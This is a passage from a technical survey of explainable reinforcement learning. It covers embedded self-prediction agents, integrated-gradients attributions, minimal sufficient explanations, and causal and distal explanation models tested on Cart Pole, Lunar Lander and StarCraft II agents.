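3. The combining network moves its output for that step towards r + γC′(Q_F′(s′, a*)), where C′ is the older combining function.

If the step ended the game, the targets are just F and r. Every K updates, the agent replaces the older copy with the current networks. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues instead shifted the copy slightly toward the current networks at every update.

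Suppose a car covers 5 metres in a step and earns a reward of 1. The two features are the metres it covers and whether the drive ends safely. In the new state, the older copy gives braking the highest value, 4, and predicts another 20 metres and 0.8 for a safe end if the car brakes. With γ = 0.9, the distance prediction moves towards 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, the safe-end prediction towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the action value towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

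The reward error changes only the combining network, so the network that predicts distance learns from distances alone. If the reward error could also change the prediction network, training might turn "distance" into whatever number was most useful for earning reward, and the label would no longer describe it.

The predictions describe what will happen if the agent follows its policy, but the policy depends on the action values, which come from the predictions. When the agent learns a better way to drive, its old predictions become wrong, and correcting them changes the action values and perhaps the policy again. The older copy helps by holding the policy fixed for a while, which gives the predictions time to adjust to it.

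### What the convergence theorem promises

Lin and colleagues proved that this process can converge for ESP-Table, a version that uses a table to store one list of predictions for each state and action. The combining function is also a table, with one action value in each cell, so a rule h first sorts the possible lists of predictions into a finite number of cells, for example by rounding.

This can work only if situations in the same cell should have the same value. If the only feature is distance, a 20-metre drive falls into the same cell whether it ends safely or in a crash, and no single value is right for both. A condition called Bellman sufficiency rules this out. It is defined using a Q-learning update that replaces the old estimate completely and averages over the possible next states. The features and h are Bellman sufficient if any two state-action pairs whose updated predictions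 fall into the same cell also have equal updated action values. This must hold for every ESP model that uses those features and that h, including the bad ones that occur during training.

The theorem also assumes that very small changes in the predictions don't move them to another cell. As is usual for Q-learning, it assumes that the agent keeps updating every action in every state, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Then for any error tolerance, there is a finite K for which, with probability 1, the policy converges to the best one and the predictions end up within that tolerance of the truth.

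The proof considers each interval between replacements of the older copy. The copy is fixed during an interval, so the predictions have a fixed target, settle close to it and stop changing cells. The value in each cell then has a fixed target too, which Bellman sufficiency ensures is the same for every situation in the cell. If K is large enough, each interval therefore has almost the same effect as one exact update of all the action values. Repeated updates bring the policy's value close to the best possible value. A table allows only finitely many policies, so once the remaining error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, the policy must be the best one. After that, the policy stays fixed and only the predictions still have to converge.

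The theorem doesn't specify how large K must be. In the proof, the policy's shortfall can be as large as the error of a single interval multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)². With the discount factor of 0.99 used in Cart Pole, that multiplier is 19,800. This is a worst case, but it shows the guarantee may require very accurate updates. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for K = 1, when there is no waiting period. The theorem also doesn't cover the neural networks in their experiments, and it gives no way to check whether a designer's features are sufficient. A single feature equal to the reward would be enough to learn the action values, but then the explanation would only be the action value.

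### Splitting a preference exactly

If the combining function is a weighted sum, each prediction's share of a preference is its weight times the difference between its values for the two actions. A neural network has no such fixed weights, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method usually compares an input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image. In an ESP model, the baseline is the predictions for the less preferred action, b, so the result explains why the agent chose a over b.

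Let x be the list of predictions for action a, and y the list for action b. Imagine moving in a straight line from y to x. After a fraction t of the way, the point is

z(t) = y + t(x − y)

By the chain rule, the output of C changes along the line at the rate

dC/dt = Σ (∂C/∂zᵢ)(xᵢ − yᵢ)

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change on the left, and xᵢ − yᵢ is constant, so it comes out of the integral:

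C(x) − C(y) = Σ θᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), where θᵢ = ∫ (∂C/∂zᵢ) dt

The left side is the agent's preference for a over b. Each θᵢ is the average effect of prediction i along the line, and θᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) is that prediction's contribution. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the contributions add up to the preference. They approximated the integral with 30 steps.

A car's combining function might multiply the expected distance by the chance of ending safely. For braking, it predicts 20 metres and a chance of 1, which gives 20. For keeping its speed, it predicts 30 metres and a chance of 0.5, which gives 15, so the preference for braking is 5. Along the line between the two predictions, the chance averages 0.75 and the distance averages 25 metres. Braking shortens the distance by 10 metres, which contributes −10 × 0.75 = −7.5, and raises the chance of ending safely by 0.5, which contributes 0.5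 × 25 = 12.5. The two contributions add up to 5.

But other paths also give exact splits. If the path first raises the chance to 1 and then shortens the distance, safety contributes 0.5 × 30 = 15 and distance contributes −10. In the opposite order, the contributions are 10 and −5. All three splits add up to 5. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any path gives the right total, although paths other than the straight line may treat interchangeable inputs differently. Several sets of mathematical requirements lead to the straight line, but the method still rests on assumptions, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The soundness of an ESP explanation guarantees that the contributions add up to the size of the preference, but not that 12.5 is the only correct answer to how much safety mattered.

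The derivation also requires the slope of C to exist and change smoothly. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this can fail in networks with ReLU units, a common component whose slope jumps at zero.

### Learning results

Lin and colleagues tested ESP agents in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings that produce three types of soldier, each of which beats one of the others. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has been destroyed after 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses. The agent's only reward is 1 for a win.

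The main Tug of War agent has 17 features. Twelve measure the damage that each type of soldier does to each of the four bases, four record which base is destroyed or ends up weakest, and one records whether the game lasts 40 rounds. A larger agent has 131 features.

The researchers compared each ESP agent with two ordinary DQN agents. One had the same layers as the ESP agent, including the narrow layer that holds the ESP agent's predictions, but learned only from rewards. The other fed the state directly into a network like the ESP agent's combining function. The researchers trained each agent ten times from scratch.

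In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents needed about the same amount of experience and ended up performing about equally well. In Tug of War, the 17-feature ESP agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% against the opponent it had trained on, while the ordinary agent with the same 17-number layer consistently failed to learn. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers are too few for a network that has to learn for itself what they should represent. The ordinary agent with a 131-number layer did learn, though more slowly than its ESP counterpart.

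The same narrow layer therefore worked when people had defined its contents. The features also gave the ESP agent information about damage throughout the game, while the ordinary agents had only the final result to learn from. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from this extra information and how much from the layer's structure.

To check the predictions, the researchers ran simulations from test states and compared the outcomes with the agent's predictions. The errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole, the errors rose sharply before they fell, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, which makes the outcome easy to predict at first.

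### Flaws that the explanations exposed

In one Cart Pole example, the cart was near the right end of the track and still moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent preferred to push left, mainly because of the cart's position, as it should. Lin and colleagues then gave it the mirror image of this state, with the cart about to leave the track on the left, but the agent still preferred to push left. The explanation showed that it gave too much weight to the pole's angle and too little to the edge of the track, a problem that its average score did not reveal. The researchers think the agent rarely encountered such situations in training and suggest more practice on the left side.

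The Tug of War agent made some choices for sensible reasons. When enemy Immortals, one of the three types of soldier, threatened its top base, it bought soldiers for the top lane instead of the bottom one. It predicted that the Immortals would do 80% damage to the top base if it bought for the bottom lane and almost none if it bought for the top lane. This prediction contributed most to its preference for the top lane.

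Against an opponent it had not trained on, the agent faced a large attack on its bottom base and had enough money to defend it. It bought only one building for Banelings, another type of soldier, and lost the base and the game. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with a larger purchase for the same lane. The agent had predicted that the larger purchase would protect the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected its own Banelings to do in the top lane, in effect saving money for a later attack. The researchers believe it made this mistake because its training opponent had never beaten it that way. In another lost game, the agent again favoured attacking the enemy's bottom base over defending its own top base, and they suggest it had become too specialised against one opponent.

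These explanations only narrow down where a mistake lies. The agent may have predicted too much damage in the top lane, or it may have predicted the damage correctly and valued it too highly. An engineer could tell which by comparing the predictions with simulated games.

Lin and colleagues did not run a user study but propose one as future work. They chose the example states and interpreted the bars themselves, using their detailed knowledge of each game. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, people without that knowledge found reward bars demanding even with six kinds of reward, while the larger Tug of War agent makes 131 predictions for every action.

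## How small an explanation can be

When an agent makes too many predictions for a person to compare, one option is to show only a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), a smallest set of favourable components that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones. Depending on the decision, this set can range from a single component to most of the list.

### From course advice to game-playing agents

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) developed the idea for planning systems that already have the probability of every outcome. One system recommended pairs of courses to university students, and another prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. Each system calculates the value of an action as a sum of terms, where each term is a reward multiplied by the expected number of times the system will receive it.

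By one definition, an explanation is sufficient if its terms prove that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if each omitted term brings its lowest possible reward. In the course system, such explanations needed one of the four possible terms in 134 of 182 situations and two in the other 48. In the handwashing system, they used between two and six of 19 possible terms.

Students who tried the course system kept asking why its recommendation was better than the courses they preferred. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) built the MSX around that question, which compares just two actions. Its agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, and has nine kinds of reward, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state the agent prefers moving right to moving up. Four kinds of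 reward count against moving right, by 0.20 in total. The three largest in its favour add up to 0.22, more than the 0.20 against it, so those three form the MSX. For most pairs of actions, one kind of reward was enough.

A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set, MSX−, which shows why every reason in the first set is necessary. In an invented example, a car prefers braking to keeping its speed. Avoiding a collision contributes +5, obeying the speed limit +3 and saving fuel +1, while lost time contributes −5.5 and discomfort −0.5. The unfavourable total is 6, so the first set must include both the collision and the speed limit, which add up to 8. Without the speed limit, the smaller of the two, only 5 remains. Lost time alone outweighs that, so MSX− contains only lost time.

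Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the 2009 definition is stricter and gives longer explanations, partly because it assumes the worst possible value for every omitted term. Their own version uses the unfavourable values the agent actually predicted. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) still uses both sets from Juozapaitis and colleagues.

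All these versions require the components to add up to the action value. The predictions in an ESP model don't add up to it, so in 2020 Lin and colleagues applied the same rule to the contributions from integrated gradients instead.

### Why the largest components come first

Let c₁, …, cₙ be the contributions to a preference for action a over action b, and let D be the total size of the negative ones. An MSX is a smallest set E of positive contributions for which

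Σ cᵢ > D, summing over the components i in E

Such a set always exists. The agent prefers a, so all the positive contributions together must exceed D.

Adding up the positive contributions from largest to smallest until the total exceeds D gives an MSX. If this takes k components, then the k − 1 largest did not exceed D, and no other set of k − 1 components can have a higher total, so no smaller set is sufficient.

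A similar argument gives a minimum size. If c_max is the largest positive contribution, the components in E add up to at most |E| × c_max, where |E| is their number. This total must be greater than D, so

|E| > D / c_max

Three invented decisions show how much the size can vary.

| Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Preference | Size of the MSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +1, +1 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
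| twenty of +1 | −15.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| a hundred of +1 | none | 100 | 1 |

In the first decision, the +5 alone outweighs the −4, so a person can ignore the other two favourable components and still see why the agent prefers a.

The second decision has no short explanation in terms of its own components. The limit is 15.5/1, so the MSX must contain at least sixteen of them. The 4,845 ways to choose sixteen components out of twenty are all equally good. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by taking the components in a fixed order, so which four are left out depends only on their names.

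The third explanation is short but unrepresentative. Its one component accounts for 1% of the preference, and the MSX would look the same if the other 99 components didn't exist. Erwig et al. and Juozapaitis et al. instead describe the MSX as empty when, as here, nothing counts against the preferred action, although their formulas require a total greater than zero and so need one component. An informed reader can at least infer from an empty set that the action is better in every respect, but the set contains none of the hundred reasons.

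The limit is only a minimum size for the MSX. For example, with contributions of +5, ten of +1 and −9, the limit is two components, but the MSX has six.

Khan and colleagues suggest that a long explanation is a sign that another action is nearly as good. In their course system, the second-best action was worth 46% of the best one on average when the explanation needed one term, and 81% when it needed two. But the length of an MSX that compares two actions also depends on how the contributions are spread. If the contributions are +5 and −4.9, the two actions are almost tied, and one component is enough to explain the preference. In the second decision in the table, the preference is 45 times as large, but the explanation needs sixteen components.

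### What "sufficient" guarantees

If the action value is a plain sum, as in reward decomposition, the components in an MSX are enough to produce the preference by themselves, as the word "sufficient" suggests. Suppose the MSX components and all the unfavourable ones take their values for a, while the rest keep their values for b. The MSX components raise the total by more than the unfavourable ones lower it, so a still comes out ahead.

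It can fail when the predictions interact. Suppose a delivery robot values an action at x × y, where x is 1 if the parcel arrives and y is 1 if it is undamaged. Action a achieves both and action b neither, so going from b to a changes the predictions from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and raises the value from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between these points, each prediction averages ½. Since each is multiplied by the other, integrated gradients gives each a contribution of ½.

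These contributions add up to exactly 1. None of them counts against a, so by the formula the MSX is a single prediction, for example that the parcel arrives. But changing only that prediction gives 1 × 0 = 0, which is no better than b.

The failure is worse when a also has a small drawback. Suppose a uses battery power worth 0.2, so the robot prefers a to b by 0.8. The contributions are now +0.5, +0.5 and −0.2, and one favourable prediction is again enough for an MSX. But if the robot expected the parcel to arrive damaged, a would still use the battery power, so it would be worth −0.2 and the robot would prefer b.

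So an MSX from integrated gradients is sufficient only in the sense that its contributions outweigh the negative ones. They don't predict the result of an intervention, because the half credited to the parcel's arrival already assumes that the parcel's condition improves at the same time.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that the problem extends well beyond products of two numbers. The theorems cover methods that meet two requirements. The contributions must add up to the whole difference in output, and an input that doesn't interact with the others must get the same contribution as it would alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, both popular methods, meet these requirements. For moderately rich classes of models, the contributions alone don't guarantee that a person can predict a model's response to a changed input better than by guessing. Such a guarantee would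 require strong additional assumptions about the training method or the data.

An ESP model can avoid this problem because its combining function receives only the named predictions. An engineer can overwrite some of them and recalculate the action value. With 17 predictions, there are 131,072 possible sets to change, which is few enough to try them all. With 131, there are about 2.7 × 10³⁹, which is too many to try, and taking the largest contributions first no longer guarantees the smallest set because the effect of each prediction depends on the others. The agent may also never produce some of the altered combinations, such as a destroyed base that has taken no damage. The combining network wasn't trained on those, so its output for them may mean little.

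### An agent with 131 predictions

Lin and colleagues' examples show that an MSX can work well with a single prediction. In a dangerous Lunar Lander state, the agent strongly preferred its main engine to its left one, and the prediction about landing safely was enough to explain why. A prediction about speed was enough to explain why it didn't leave all the engines off.

The larger Tug of War agent was harder to present because its 131 predictions did not fit on a single chart. Lin and colleagues had to divide them into 11 clusters, such as the damage to each base and the soldiers that would survive in each lane. In one game, enemy Immortals threatened the agent's bottom base, and it bought eight buildings that produce Marines, which beat Immortals. They compared this choice with buying five buildings that produce Banelings, which lose to Immortals.

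The explanation made sense to people who knew the game. The largest contribution in the MSX came from the damage the Immortals would do to the bottom base. The damage the Marines would inflict also mattered, though their number contributed almost nothing. Lin and colleagues call the MSX critical for understanding such a preference quickly. They also say that interface design becomes important with so many features, and that people should be able to explore the predictions and contributions step by step, as needed.

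The full charts also revealed a fault: some predicted numbers of surviving soldiers were negative, which is impossible. A person who saw only the MSX would have missed this unless it happened to include one of those predictions. An engineer looking for faults therefore has a reason to read the full charts, even when the MSX justifies the decision.

Some agents have far more than twenty components. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced HRA, describes an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man with close to 1,800 generalized value functions. If their contributions were as even as those in the twenty-component example, an MSX could contain hundreds of items.

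### Are shorter explanations easier to use?

A shorter explanation isn't always quicker to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with agents that move through a maze. Each explanation was a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A complete tree showed the agent's action in every position, while a contrastive tree showed it only where it differed from the rule of a character called Alice, and otherwise read "same as Alice". Participants had to memorise Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

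The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The rest used both small trees, with four or five endpoints, and large trees, with nine or ten, to predict what an agent would do.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
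| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the four conditions. Complete trees were therefore better on at least one measure whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and they were never significantly worse. In the third row, the contrastive tree had about half as many endpoints, but people answered no faster. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of the smaller tree, though they did not test this.

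This is only indirect evidence about MSXs, because the trees described an agent's behaviour throughout the maze, while an MSX explains one preference in one situation. No one in the study had to read 131 items, either. Narayanan and colleagues expect much larger complete trees to be hard to follow, which could favour contrastive trees. But an MSX is also contrastive, so its reader has to keep an alternative in mind too, and the number of components doesn't measure that effort.

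### Grouping, hierarchy and detail on demand

Grouping replaces many components with a few broader ones. Khan and colleagues needed it to keep their explanations short, because their course system has 117.4 million possible states and an explanation with a term for each would be useless to a student. They combined all the states that earn the same value of a given reward, which left four terms. Erwig and Kumar, in *Explanations for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, also start from finely divided values, then merge, filter and aggregate them into a comparison between a solution and an alternative.

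When an explanation groups several effects together, it shows only their net result, which can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a manoeuvre scores +10 for making a collision with another car less likely and −9 for making a collision with a cyclist more likely. Combined under "safety", these become +1, so the manoeuvre looks slightly safer even though it moves most of the danger from car occupants to cyclists.

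Grouping can also make any explanation look short. If a designer puts all twenty of the +1 components under one heading, the MSX shrinks from sixteen items to one, even though the decision still depends on just as many things. The size of an MSX therefore means little unless the reader knows how broad its components are, and it is not a fair way to compare two agents whose designers chose different components.

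A hierarchy keeps the details below the headings. A passenger might see "safety +1" and open it to find the +10 and the −9. Lin and colleagues propose explanations at several levels of detail as future work. However, a small net figure gives the passenger no reason to look further, so they may never see the component for the cyclist one level down. A designer could reduce this problem by showing each group's favourable and unfavourable totals separately. Someone still has to decide which components belong together, and grouping them by type of road user would expose conflicts that grouping by type of manoeuvre might not.

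Showing details on demand lets the person asking choose what to see, which suits an engineer with time to investigate much better than a driver with two seconds to react. It also hides whatever nobody thinks to ask about, including the alternatives. For example, an MSX that explains why a car braked instead of keeping its speed doesn't explain why it didn't swerve. Khan and colleagues' original version covered every alternative at once, which made the explanation longer. In Tug of War, the agent can have thousands of possible purchases in a single round, and comparing the chosen one with each alternative takes a separate MSX.

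## Causal models of what actions bring about, 2019–2023

An embedded self-prediction agent can predict that a purchase will protect its base, but its predictions don't show the steps in between. Those steps matter in a strategy game because many actions help only indirectly. For example, a supply depot allows the player to have a larger army, which destroys the enemy's buildings. Causal models represent such chains, so an explanation can follow an action through to its eventual reward.

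### Variables, equations and actions

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations, where each equation calculates one variable from its direct causes. In an invented example, rain and speed have no equations because their values come from outside the model, the road's grip depends on the rain, and the car's stopping distance depends on grip and speed. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph.

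The direction of the arrows determines which other values change when one is changed directly. If a road crew spreads grit, an engineer can model the effect by setting grip to a higher value, ignoring its usual equation and recalculating the stopping distance. The rain stays the same because no arrow runs from grip to rain. A correlation between rain and grip has no direction, so it can't show that changing the grip leaves the rain unchanged. The same kind of calculation helps answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

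Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, added an agent's actions to the graph. In their action influence model, each arrow carries an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified StarCraft II with nine state variables and four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. When the agent trains marines, the size of its army depends on its depots and barracks:

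army size = F_train(supply depots, barracks)

The size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings the army destroys when it attacks. These two variables serve as the model's rewards, and no arrows leave them.

### Why supply depots and not barracks?

If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, a complete explanation lists every variable along the arrows from that action to the rewards, with its current value. Here the chain runs from supply depots to army size, then to destroyed units and buildings.

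In a large graph, such a chain could overwhelm the reader. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. Unlike an MSX, which keeps the largest contributions, this rule selects variables by their position in the graph, regardless of the size of their effects. The supply-depot chain is so short that the rule removes nothing.

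To answer "Why not build barracks?", the method compares the first chain with a second one, which runs from barracks to army size to the same rewards. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units. The method looks for the values under which building barracks would have been the right choice. In the published example, these match the real values except that the agent would have three supply depots instead of one, and the method keeps only that difference.

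A template turns this into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out both numbers and also the army, which is the reason depots help. The paper doesn't show the calculation that leads to three depots, so a reader can't check it.

### Learning the equations

A person has to draw the graph, but the equations come from the agent's experience. The agent stores its training steps, as an ESP agent does, and a regression method fits the equations to random batches of them. With linear regression, the equation for army size might be

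army size = w₀ + w₁ × supply depots + w₂ × barracks

where the method adjusts the three weights until the predictions fit. A step in which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equation for that action. Madumal and colleagues also tried decision trees and small neural networks, but linear regression was adequate in most cases.

To check the equations, the researchers used them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, they calculated the difference between the predicted and current values of its variable, then chose the action whose equation gave the largest difference as their prediction. This assumes that the agent always takes the action with the biggest effect, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation.

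Accuracy ranged from about 56% in Bipedal Walker, a simulated walking robot, to 94.7% in StarCraft II. The method can't properly handle Bipedal Walker's actions, which are continuous quantities rather than a short list of choices. In Cart Pole, which has only two actions, the model was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing among four actions in StarCraft II would be right 25% of the time, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always predicting the agent's most frequent action.

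### The study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people. They recruited 120 participants online and divided them evenly among four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw only the clips. A second could ask "why" and "why not" questions and received causal explanations with the relevant part of the graph. A third received a more detailed version of the graph. The fourth received simpler statements that an action was likely to increase a variable, based on a template from Khan and colleagues (2009).

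Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value compared with clips only |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None (clips only) | 8.53 | – |

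The causal group also did significantly better than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the group without explanations did little better than that. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the causal group averaged 10.90 and the group without explanations 8.47, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. Causal explanations thus improved predictions modestly, and extra detail brought no measurable benefit.

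Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, more sufficiently detailed and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. Their ratings of how well they understood did not differ significantly (p = 0.316), even though the causal group predicted better. No measure of trust differed significantly either. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, a good explanation should not have increased trust.

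### What an action makes possible later

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers studied how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations of a StarCraft II agent. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game, followed by time, usually in the form of a future action. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third.

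A distal explanation adds the later action. It combines the causal graph with two other components:

- a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's choices, with no more endpoints than the agent has actions;
- a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, trained to predict the action that the current one enables.

The tree supplies conditions such as "more than two barracks", and the graph removes those with no causal connection to the action. If the agent trains marines, the older explanation would mention a larger army and the goal of destroying the enemy. The distal explanation would add that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training marines makes an attack possible.

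For a "why not" question, the method changes a value in the tree until the tree's choice changes. In one branch, the tree builds supply depots if the agent has at most five army units and more than two barracks. The agent has three barracks, and lowering that number to 1.99 makes the tree choose barracks instead, so the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99. A reader can trace exactly where the 1.99 comes from, which was not possible in the earlier example with three supply depots.

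The trees predicted the agents' actions better than the causal equations did in all six tests. The middle column gives the most accurate of the three regression methods.

| Test | Causal equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

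A second study had 90 participants, who each saw three scenarios with different kinds of explanation. In two scenarios, a battle and a rescue, they predicted the agent's next action. They were correct 60% and 80% of the time with distal explanations, compared with 38% and 62% without explanations. Accuracy with the older causal explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from accuracy with distal explanations.

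In the third scenario, the participant and the agent had to build a series of structures together, and participants were asked what they should do next. They answered correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with causal ones and 46% with none. The researchers leave open why the advantage was so much larger here. A likely reason is that a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing to do, which distal explanations include.

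All the graphs were still handmade, and the researchers warn that drawing them may become infeasible in larger domains.

### Finding the graph from experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the arrows from the agent's experience as well. Their model predicts the next state from the current state and action. To decide whether variable u directly causes variable v at the next step, they use a conditional independence test to check whether u still helps to predict v when all the other current variables, including the action, are known. If it does, they add an arrow from u to v.

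The condition "when all the other current variables are known" is needed because an agent's habits create misleading correlations. In Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II game in which the player has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible, the agent builds more supply depots as time passes, so game time and the number of depots rise together. When the researchers skipped the tests and relied only on the network's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each input, the weight for game time as a cause of the number of depots was about 0.78. Using the tests removed the arrow from game time to the number of depots.

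Yu and colleagues prove that such tests identify the correct arrows under two assumptions. The first is that the variables at the next step are independent of one another given the current state and action. The second is that whenever two variables appear independent, the reason is the structure of the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out.

After finding the arrows, the method trains a network for each variable that uses only the variable's direct causes. The weights on those causes depend on the action, so dropping causes with low weights gives a separate graph for each action, as in an action influence model. To explain a choice, the method simulates the next few steps and traces every path from the action to a reward. In one Build-Marine example, the agent builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then grows from 1 to 6, and four steps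 after the original choice there are 6 marines, up from none.

In an artificial environment with five variables, four actions and many misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the known dependencies, compared with 90.0% for attention weights without the tests. Finding a separate graph for each action from the start recovered 97.0%.

People still choose what can appear in the graph, and the tests cannot add a variable that was left out. StarCraft II's interface supplies hundreds of variables for Build-Marine, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues reduced them to six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. They also defined the actions, the rewards and the conditions that end the game.

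A missing arrow is also hard to interpret. The Build-Marine graph has no arrow from workers to money, although any human player knows that more workers bring in more money. The researchers attribute this to the agent rarely having tried to build more workers during exploration. In a version of Lunar Lander, they found no causes for whether the spacecraft comes to rest. They again attribute this to a lack of examples, but they also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a dataset with too few examples to show what makes the craft come to rest can't show that the policy ignores it.

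More recent work speeds up the search for causal links but still relies on people to list the variables. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that conditional independence tests become extremely slow as graphs grow. For each pair of variables, they instead estimate how much a change in one would alter the other with the rest held fixed, and draw an arrow if the estimate is clearly different from zero. Their variables for the strategy game MicroRTS are counts of units, such as enemy barracks, that experts nominated. They relied on experts because even methods that discover concepts automatically need people to group, prune and align the results. They also assume that the list contains every relevant variable.

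### Right about the world, wrong about the agent

If a StarCraft II agent built a supply depot every two minutes regardless of the state of the game, an explanation generated from an action influence model would still be that depots allow a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy. This would correctly describe how the game works but not why the agent built the depot.

The 2020 paper on distal explanations, by the team that introduced the action influence model, also raises this objection. It acknowledges that the model's equations represent the environment and not the policy, so they can show that an action was sensible but not what led the agent to take it. In the terms used for written explanations, such an account can be plausible and even factually correct without being faithful.

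Prediction accuracy provides a partial answer. If a model predicts 97% of an agent's actions in StarCraft II, its account of those actions can't be entirely arbitrary. This supports the decision tree more than the causal equations, because the tree learned from the agent's choices, although in Lunar Lander it was wrong about more than a quarter of the actions. But two rules can agree on nearly every action and use different variables. Army size grows with time, so a tree that looks only at army size might predict the two-minute builder quite well. To find out which variable the agent uses, an experimenter would have to change the army size while holding the time fixed.

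Yu and colleagues offer a stronger reply by training the policy inside the causal model. Their agent collects some real experience, the model learns from it, and the agent then practises on steps the model simulates. The agent therefore learns about the consequences of its actions from the same model that produces the explanations. Its performance was close to that of agents trained with ordinary, densely connected models in all four test environments, so the readable structure reduced performance only slightly.

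The missing arrow between workers and money may accurately reflect what the agent learned. The simulated steps in which it practised would have shown no extra income from extra workers, so it had little opportunity to learn of this benefit. An explanation that leaves the benefit out is still wrong about StarCraft II.

The reply has a limit, because the policy is still a separate neural network that maps the state directly to an action without using the graph. Training in the causal model makes it likely that the policy and the explanation reflect the same model of the environment, but it doesn't show which parts of that model determined a particular action. In the Lunar Lander example, Yu and colleagues fitted the causal model to a policy they had already trained, so the policy hadn't been trained in the causal model at all.

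The same confusion continues in later work. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a causal model alongside a policy and scores each state variable by how strongly it affects the next state. That score contains no term for the policy, so it would be the same for a good agent and a bad one. The survey reports that the resulting explanations varied 82% less than random ones, but varying less than random is a low standard for an explanation of why an agent acted.

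Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that a fixed causal graph of traffic would become too large and need constant revision as the scene changes. Their method, CEMA, instead needs only a simulator that can play a traffic scene forward with some randomness. To explain why a car changed lanes after another vehicle cut in and slowed down, CEMA simulates many possible continuations from a moment before the lane change. It then checks which behaviour by other vehicles tends to accompany the lane change, and how the car's expected rewards differ with and without the lane change. The resulting explanation is that changing lanes gets the car to its goal sooner because the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

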